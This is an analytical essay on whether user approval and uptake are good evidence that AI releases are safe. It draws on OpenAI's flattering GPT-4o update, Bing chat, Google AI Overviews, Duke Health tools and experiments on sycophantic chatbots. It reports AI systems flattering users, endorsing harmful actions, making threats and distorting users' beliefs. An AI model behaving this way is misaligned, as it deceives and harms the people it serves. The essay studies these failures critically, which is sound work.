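The company has nevertheless expanded a release partly because of how users responded. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it began showing adverts in February 2026 to adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. In March it reported that the adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, that few people dismissed them, and that they were becoming more relevant. It called these "positive signals" that supported the next phase and announced pilots in Canada,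 Australia and New Zealand. By August it had added five more countries, including Brazil and Japan.

User signals are weak evidence here, though OpenAI had other protections, such as keeping adverts away from health and politics. A person who scrolls past an advert hasn't dismissed it, so a low dismissal rate may reflect indifference rather than approval. Free users who disliked the adverts could avoid them only by paying for a plan without them or accepting fewer messages a day, so staying didn't mean that they approved. And if someone believed a misleading advert, neither trust nor the dismissal rate would have changed.

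### Brundage's objection

In its March 2025 post, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden jump. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and took part in the 2019 discussions, objected within days. He said that the belief had nothing to do with OpenAI's caution, and that the staged release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment.

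The history matters because people might draw a rule from it. Brundage thought the post was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns are treated as alarmist and anyone who wants to act on them needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Who bears the burden of proof determines how far uptake can justify wider access, though Brundage was not discussing uptake. Suppose a stage ends with happy users, no reports of injury and no study of the system's effects on people over a year. If critics have to prove danger, the developer widens access, and user satisfaction seems to rebut the critics even though nobody has investigated their concerns. If the developer has to show that wider access is safe, it keeps access as it is, because user satisfaction isn't evidence about the system's effects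 over a year.

Altman has since put the burden closer to where Brundage wanted it. In April 2026 he wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax its constraints as evidence came in. In the same statement he called the worry about GPT-2 "obviously in retrospect" misplaced, though he credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. I don't think the two remarks fit together well. If caution under uncertainty is right, it was right in 2019, and a harmless result doesn't show that the worry was a mistake.

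The blogger thezvi made much the same point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to the March 2025 post. He argued that the concerns about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI released the model in steps to test them while it could still stop. He supports iterative deployment for now, but only if the developer uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

To learn from a release, the developer has to look for problems and decide beforehand what would make it stop the rollout. If it treats uptake as proof of success and measures only how many users stayed, a harmful but popular system will never give it a reason to stop.

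The fourth premise has critics. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always do so, because a new system may differ greatly from the last. thezvi lists several past OpenAI models that felt like jumps, and expects the most important jumps to come later. If new models differ that much, a chatbot's popularity at one level of ability would be a poor guide to the next.

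### A failed launch at Duke

Low uptake is better evidence of failure than high uptake is of success. The intensive care unit at Duke University Hospital was overcrowded, and research had shown that patients with a particular type of heart attack didn't need to be there. The unit's leaders asked for an AI tool to help emergency doctors identify these patients and send them elsewhere, and a team spent a year building it. One emergency doctor commented that "we don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job", and three weeks after the tool went live, the launch had failed.

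This account, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, comes from a study in which researchers followed the development and introduction of 15 AI decision-support tools at Duke Health over five years. Like the prescription checker whose warnings no doctor opened, the heart attack tool could not help anyone, however accurate it was.

The doctors' reasons for not using the tool had little to do with whether its recommendations were right. The benefits went mainly to the intensive care unit, while emergency doctors had the extra work of entering data into a separate system. Doctors also resented that managers could see whether they had followed the tool's advice. So the low uptake showed that the launch had failed, but not that the tool gave bad advice.

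The third premise fails at Duke because the people who stood to gain from the system, such as intensive care staff, were not its intended users. The more common worry is that a system will harm people who don't use it. When a system benefits people other than its users, uptake understates its value.

Duke did better with a tool for finding patients whose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, was mild enough to treat outside the hospital. When the team asked emergency doctors what bothered them, they said follow-up appointments for these patients were hard to arrange, so the team worked on that too. The hospital also began to judge the doctors partly on how well they handled these cases. These changes gave doctors good reasons to use the tool but did not make its predictions more accurate. Uptake can therefore rise because of easier follow-up and new incentives, even if the system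 has not improved.

Duke's kidney disease tool shows how misleading a count of users can be, because a single clinician used it to monitor more than 50,000 adults. Duke created this job because family doctors were already tired of automated alerts. When the tool flagged someone, the clinician checked the patient's record and messaged the family doctor only if the risk looked real.

The researchers concentrated on tools that Duke introduced successfully, so the study is a better guide to getting a tool used than to how often such tools fail. It also shows a risk of aiming for uptake. Fashion buyers at a retail company rejected a tool that advised them on what to stock, so its developers built one that helped shops decide when to cut prices. People used the second tool, although it captured much less value. The researchers think the change was worthwhile because an unused tool captures no value,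 and they are probably right. Still, Goodhart's law applies to developers who judge every tool by uptake, since they may favor tools that people will readily use over more valuable ones.

### When low uptake misleads

Low uptake may mean that nobody taught people to use the system. If a tool takes ten hours to learn and the pilot gives each nurse a 20-minute video, uptake reflects the inadequate training rather than the tool's usefulness.

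Unfamiliarity has a similar effect. People who have done a task one way for 15 years may need a month before a new way saves them any time, so a two-week stage would measure only the difficulty of switching. In that case, the developer should extend the stage rather than withdraw the system. Extending it is not always right, though, because the makers of a bad product would also say that users will get used to it.

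Justified caution is the hardest cause of low usage to recognise. Suppose a lawyer uses an AI research tool only for questions where she can look up every case it cites, which make up about a fifth of her work. Her low usage is a sign that she understands the tool. If her firm sets a target of half of all work, she can meet it only by using the tool where she can't check the answers.

The remedy is to ask people why they didn't use the system. Suppose a hospital offers a tool to 100 clinicians and 30 use it. Of the other 70, 40 had no training, 20 found the data entry too slow, and 10 stopped after noticing wrong recommendations. Training and a better interface might persuade the first 60 to use it. The wrong recommendations are the only one of these problems that could hurt a patient, so the hospital should investigate them before it gives the tool to anyone else.

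## Releases approved or defended because users liked them

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the users who had tried it liked it. Three days after completing the rollout, OpenAI began to withdraw the update, which had made the model flatter users. The episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of its mistake a week after the release and journalists later interviewed its staff.

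### Thumbs-up clicks as a training signal

Late in training, a chatbot goes through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals into the score, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

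The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had assessed the changes individually, and each looked like an improvement. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

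For example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs-up signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

The AI researcher Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes thumbs-down ratings to frustration but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs up. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs-up data always come from the person who wrote the prompt, and someone who asks whether their business plan is any good has a stake in hearing yes that a stranger reading the same exchange lacks.

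### Four checks and a launch

The update went through the four kinds of check that OpenAI normally ran before a release.

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (sets of questions) | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | Users liked the new version |

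None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but OpenAI had not told its testers to look for it. Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and a few people's misgivings. It launched the update, citing positive signals from the users who had tried it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The update's flaw made people like it more, so testing whether they liked it was unlikely to prevent the launch.

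The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

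### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would have replaced one user signal with a slower one. It might help, since people can tire of flattery, but some may still be very satisfied after six months of it.

The fuller account of 2 May went further. OpenAI said that it would:

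- treat behaviour problems, such as invented facts, deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The commitment to block launches matters most because it stops user approval from overriding other evidence. OpenAI also said it would act on qualitative signals, so a tester's doubt could block a release even without a metric to support it. It didn't say how strong the doubt would have to be. In April, testers had said the model felt slightly off, and under the new rule a hurried team could still treat a comment like that as a matter of taste.

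### Version HH

In November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymous. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers created many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. When they compared these on users, a version that staff called HH stood out.

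Four unnamed employees said users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. An unnamed member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had warned that HH felt off. Three unnamed employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The channel seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

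If the account of the contest is right, users picked the update from several candidates as well as approving it. When candidates differ in how much they flatter and users reward flattery, choosing the users' favourite tends to select the most flattering one, even if every candidate has passed the same safety tests.

Other parts of the story do not depend on anonymous sources. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and that colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those updates included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

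OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August. In October, according to four unnamed employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company aims for "healthy engagement". The growth target gave OpenAI more reason to raise the measure that had favoured HH, but it doesn't prove that the company would release a harmful update to do so.

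In another memo, Altman told staff to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted. The same article, as quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on the choices users made, millions of times a day, between pairs of answers. Prerelease versions that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on its internal tests of science and reasoning.

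### Mistake or motive

Lambert blamed the model's flattery on a training error that OpenAI had no test to catch, and said researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feelings. He wrote that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought instead that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He had talked to people who train chatbots' behaviour at several companies, and said that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

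The later reporting weakens that last point, at least for the staff who ran ChatGPT as a product. Still, the people who train a model and the people who manage the product may track different metrics, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model. The innocent explanation is more worrying for a developer choosing a success criterion, because it means that a well-intentioned team with a favourable A/B test can still release a worse model.

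### Why the test users and the public disagreed

One could also read the episode as evidence that users can tell when a system has gone wrong, and that developers should release quickly and listen to them. OpenAI's own tests missed the fault, users began to complain as soon as they received the update, and the episode lasted only about three and a half days.

This is partly true, but the people in the A/B test were users too, and OpenAI had picked them from the same population as those who complained. The two groups differed mainly in what they could see and how they could reply. People in the test judged answers to their own questions in private, where a single compliment is pleasant and may seem deserved. After the launch, people could compare notes and discover that ChatGPT was praising everybody. Some deliberately gave it bad ideas. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy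 cereal, ChatGPT described the plan as promising.

The number of people matters as well. Suppose one user in 10,000 dislikes the new tone enough to post about it. A test group of 10,000 would include about one such person, whose thumbs-down would barely change the average. The 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week would include 50,000. Their posts would also give reasons, which thumbs-down ratings don't include.

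Public complaint is an unreliable warning sign, though. GG had been the default since late March without a comparable outcry, yet Altman later counted it among the versions that were too flattering. In March, he and other executives received an early warning in the form of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were delighted, so anyone counting their emails as feedback would have recorded them as praise.

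### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to remove GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman agreed to keep the model for paying customers. He said OpenAI would look at how many people used it when deciding when to retire it. The company had already conceded, in a passage the blogger Willison quoted, that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* reports that in October Altman described GPT-4o as a model that some users really loved and that was causing some users harm.

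In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and users again begged it not to. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model on their own computers. A psychologist in the article said some users could grieve as they would for a friend, but that lonely or neurodivergent users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. The protests are therefore evidence of attachment, which may accompany benefit or harm.

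OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The figure would be several times larger with the hundreds of millions of users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* explains the retirement as a way to focus on the models most people use. But OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarises another Wall Street Journal report.

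OpenAI's public reason for withdrawing GPT-4o was low uptake, though it also had a safety reason to withdraw it. Uptake was low partly because OpenAI had moved the model behind a paywall six months earlier. If GPT-4o had stayed free and popular, the same reasoning would have favoured keeping it.

### Bing chat's first weeks

Microsoft had relied on user approval two years earlier. In February 2023 it added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft first released it as a limited preview with a waiting list, and planned to reach millions of people within weeks.

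A little over a week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. In the same post, Microsoft acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses outside its "designed tone", though it thought most people wouldn't run into this. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot made threatening comments and told a Times columnist that it loved him.

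When Microsoft repeated the 71% figure a week later, it said that the rating concerned the search and answer features. The trouble arose in long chats, so the figure was not evidence about that problem. Microsoft also did not say how many people had rated the answers, or how ordinary Bing would have scored. Its other favourable sign was engagement, and it mentioned two-hour chat sessions as proof that people were really testing the service. But the chatbot misbehaved in long sessions, which count as high engagement.

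Two weeks after the launch, Microsoft had admitted more than a million people in 169 countries, "based on strong and positive product feedback and engagement", according to its post *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. It was also adding the chatbot to its mobile apps and Skype. The small preview had done its job by exposing the fault in long chats, but the post did not mention it. Microsoft justified the wider release with feedback and engagement, which had little to do with that fault.

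After a month, Microsoft announced in *The New Bing and Edge* that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. The preview had just over a million members, so it can account for little more than 1% of those users. Microsoft has since renamed the chatbot Copilot. Sims notes in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Copilot's terms of service now describe it as a tool for entertainment and not for important decisions.

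### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries, written by a language model, that Google shows among its search results, usually at the top. Google first offered them as an experiment, and people used them billions of times. On 14 May 2024, Google's vice president for Search, Reid (2024), wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that with the summaries people "use Search more, and are more satisfied with their results". Her next sentence, beginning "So today", announced the rollout to everyone in the United States. Google expected to reach hundreds of millions of people that week.

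Within days of the release, users were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's reply, *AI Overviews*, opened by reporting higher user satisfaction and also explained the errors. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and one of the few pages on the subject was satire. Early users' satisfaction could not have shown how the system would handle questions they never asked.

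Google had other evidence. Before launch, it had people attack the system, tried it on typical queries and tested it on a share of live traffic. It said the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it already showed above its results. It also reported breaches of its content policy on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure counts harmful or obscene material, so it leaves out overviews that were wrong but neither harmful nor obscene. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forums.

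Nobody outside Google could check the satisfaction claim at the time. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, have since tested it with a browser extension that removed the overviews before people saw them. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to have overviews removed for two weeks and 396 to see Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The people without overviews were just as satisfied, found information just as easily and searched just as often.

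The experiment tested the overviews of early 2026 on desktop computers, and its sample may have been too small to detect a slight gain in satisfaction. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a second randomised experiment, from August 2026, that also did not detect a worse experience without overviews. But the software in that experiment hid them only about half the time, which would make any difference harder to detect.

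Agarwal and Sen did find that users clicked through to outside sites less often when an overview appeared, 0.38 times per search compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. Google had argued that the remaining clicks were of higher quality. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* summarises a revised version of the paper, in which visitors stayed about as long and returned to the results page about as often with overviews as without them.

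Google's AI overviews have become more accurate on at least one measure. At the New York Times's request, the startup Oumi checked 4,326 searches and found the overviews correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Google objected that the benchmark contained errors, and Oumi used AI to do the checking. Over the same months, the share of overviews whose linked sources did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, Sims reports. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries, found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims.

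Press reports turned Oumi's result into about 57 million wrong answers an hour by assuming that every search produces an overview. In Agarwal and Sen's sample, 42% of searches did. If 9% of those overviews are wrong, the total is closer to 22 million an hour.

Some of the errors concern health. In January 2026 Google removed overviews from certain searches about liver tests after a Guardian investigation. The investigation had also found advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat food, although doctors often recommend the opposite. Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and judged many of them accurate (Mathur, 2026, *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*). A reader who wrongly believes their liver result is normal because of an incomplete summary has no reason to complain about it.

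By June 2026, Google's AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. Google shows these summaries whether or not users ask for them, so that number is weak evidence of how many people want them. That month, the British competition regulator required Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features. A German court also held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

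## Whether users can tell when a system is bad for them

OpenAI's test users liked the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, but the test didn't measure how the flattery affected them. It may have had no effect. Someone who enjoys a compliment and then behaves as they would have anyway is no worse off, and their thumbs-up accurately reflects that they enjoyed it. The premise that users can tell whether a system serves them is in doubt only if people rate a system highly while it leaves them worse off. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to measure ratings and effects in the same people.

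Personal advice is a hard case for the premise that users can tell when a system is bad for them. Someone who misjudges how much time an AI tool saves them at work can find the error by timing their tasks, but they have no similar way to measure whether advice about a quarrel with their sister was good.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 11,587 prompts in which someone described something they had done or might do, and counted how often the replies endorsed the action.

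People had endorsed the action in 39% of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, and the researchers reported that the models' rate was 48% higher. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where voters had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The other 6,560 prompts described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of them.

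The headline figure is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That is almost exactly the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably a gap in percentage points, not a proportional increase. A proportional increase is undefined for the Reddit posts because the human rate there was zero.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, after publishing their analysis plans. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, without knowing that strangers had voted against that person. Each read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with a model set up to either endorse or criticise their behaviour. The endorsing model sided with users about as often as leading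 commercial chatbots do.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, reply warm or machine-like (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
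| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also trusted the model more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

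A developer running an A/B test would normally use only the kinds of measure in the lower four rows, and the sycophantic version does better on all of them.

Scepticism didn't protect users. Participants who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those who believed a person had written it, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. Others described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The more objective a participant thought the adviser was, the more the flattery affected them.

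### What the experiments leave open

Each participant used the system only once, and the 13% figure measures what people said they would do, not whether they came back. All were English speakers in the United States, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about when to apologise. Nobody established who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have been right. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where a crowd of strangers had judged the person to be in the wrong.

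The lack of a neutral condition is a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues left one out because participants often read neutral replies as quiet approval, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. It is also fairly natural to prefer a chatbot that takes your side to one that takes the other side, and that doesn't mean you would prefer it to a fair one.

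Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, added the missing condition, a neutral chatbot, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They created it by having a second model strip affirming language from the first model's replies. In one study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These measures differ from those Cheng and colleagues used, but they are close enough to suggest that criticism accounts for a good part of the earlier gap.

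The preference for flattery held up better. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

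Many of these people therefore knew what they were getting and seem to have chosen comfort deliberately, which supports the premise that users can judge. But a count of choices would show only that most people preferred the sycophantic system, and a developer could easily take that to mean they thought its advice was better.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the Cheng experiments established a causal effect and called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on what users prefer. Meng doubted the human baselines because highly rated online comments may not represent how people talk to someone they know, and people flatter each other too.

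In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single baseline is imperfect, since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and got similar results with paid online workers. It is still unknown whether a user's friends would have agreed with the user as often as the models did. The choice of baseline affects the 49% figure much more than the experiments, which compared people randomly assigned to different replies.

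Meng also warned, in a passage quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, that reducing sycophancy could reduce "the perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption". If he is right, a developer who reduces sycophancy will see uptake fall, and a developer who judges updates by uptake will reject the change. According to Neuroscience News, the social psychologist Anat Perry made a similar point in a commentary published alongside the experiments, writing that goals such as users' long-term development "do not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics".

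### Thumbs-up for conversations that could do harm

Paid volunteers in an experiment may not behave as people do when they have a real decision to make. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could harm users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values.

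Claude models sorted the private conversations so that no researcher had to read them. More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300, for distorted judgement in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted action in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software.

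The severe cases are so rare that even a low classification error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those errors would make up about two thirds of the severe distorted-belief cases.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same sorting to more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds of harm. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't just reflect people giving more generous ratings when they talk about their relationships.

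The result changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. If users seemed to have acted against their own values, or to have taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Typically, someone had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and came back saying things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But if users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average. Some of these people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of their new beliefs, and most of them still held those beliefs.

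The low ratings are the study's best evidence that users can recognise a bad system, since people marked the advice down once they saw what it had done. But the result comes partly from the method. The classifier often identified harmful actions and judgements by the user's regret, and someone who has just written that they regret taking the advice is quite likely to press thumbs down. These cases would not include anyone who regretted the advice and never came back, or who never noticed the harm.

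False beliefs are unlikely to be corrected in the same way. Someone who still holds a false belief, such as a reader whom an AI Overview has wrongly reassured about a liver test, has no reason to complain. A developer who waits for complaints will therefore hear about regretted text messages long before it hears about imaginary conspiracies, if it ever does.

It also matters when people rate an answer, and most who do so rate it before they have used it. Suppose Claude drafts a harsh message for a user to send to their brother. The user may press thumbs up after reading the draft and thumbs down after the brother replies, and only the second rating reflects the message's effect.

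These data are observational, so Sharma and colleagues could not know how the same users would have rated a better answer. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that people who give feedback may differ from other users, and that they tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer and that developers use to score answers during training. This one had also been trained on honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. The share of harmful answers barely changed. The preference model was therefore less biased towards harm than thumbs-up clicks, but it didn't filter out harmful answers.

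### A month of daily conversations

In a longer experiment on loneliness and dependence, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

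The result that attracted the most concern is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. This held after the researchers controlled for participants' earlier scores on the same measures. But participants chose how long to talk, averaging from 1 to 28 minutes a day, and people whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more because of it. The data therefore don't support the claim, in one of the paper's headings, that daily use "impacts" loneliness.

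The study also cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier, because every participant used it. Loneliness fell slightly over the month on average, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could have caused this.

The causal results are the differences between the assigned groups. The engaging voice increased average use by about 40% compared with text, from 4.4 to 6.2 minutes a day. For the same amount of use, people in both voice groups ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose their topics.

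The comparisons of loneliness and dependence still need some caution, because the researchers adjusted them for daily use, which the type of chatbot had changed. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can create or hide differences. The voice advantage also shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

Given these results, minutes of use are a poor guide to how users are doing. Switching from text to the engaging voice raised use with no sign that it made people worse off on average, yet the people who used the chatbot most were doing worst. Taking the chatbot away from heavy users might hurt them if loneliness drives their use, while giving them more of it would hurt them if heavy use drives loneliness. Either way, a developer could not tell from the usage figures that the most active users were lonely.

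### Asking again later

Developers often reply that quick reactions are the problem and that they should measure later ones. After its April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A developer could ask for ratings weeks later, survey people about their past use, or count who is still using the system after a month. These measures are meant to get closer to people's informed preferences, because by then people have seen some of the results.

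Delayed ratings correct some mistakes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers, to its internal calculations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest expressed emotion, claimed life experience and acted as if it cared about the relationship.

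In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants found the warm versions less engaging over time and partly because they got used to the cold ones. A developer who asked only on the first day would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold. Participants never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful, so they would have answered a question about helpfulness much the same way at any time.

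In another study, time did not help users recognize that a chatbot could be bad for them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 American adults talk to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks, or not use one. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. From the first session to the last, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and understanding than the others, and their sense that it understood them grew.

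By the end, though, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social lives than people in the neutral group, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference was small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others or in their general mood. Still, ratings of the chatbot would have missed this harm in all three weeks, and people who find their friends slightly less satisfying than before have little reason to blame a chatbot.

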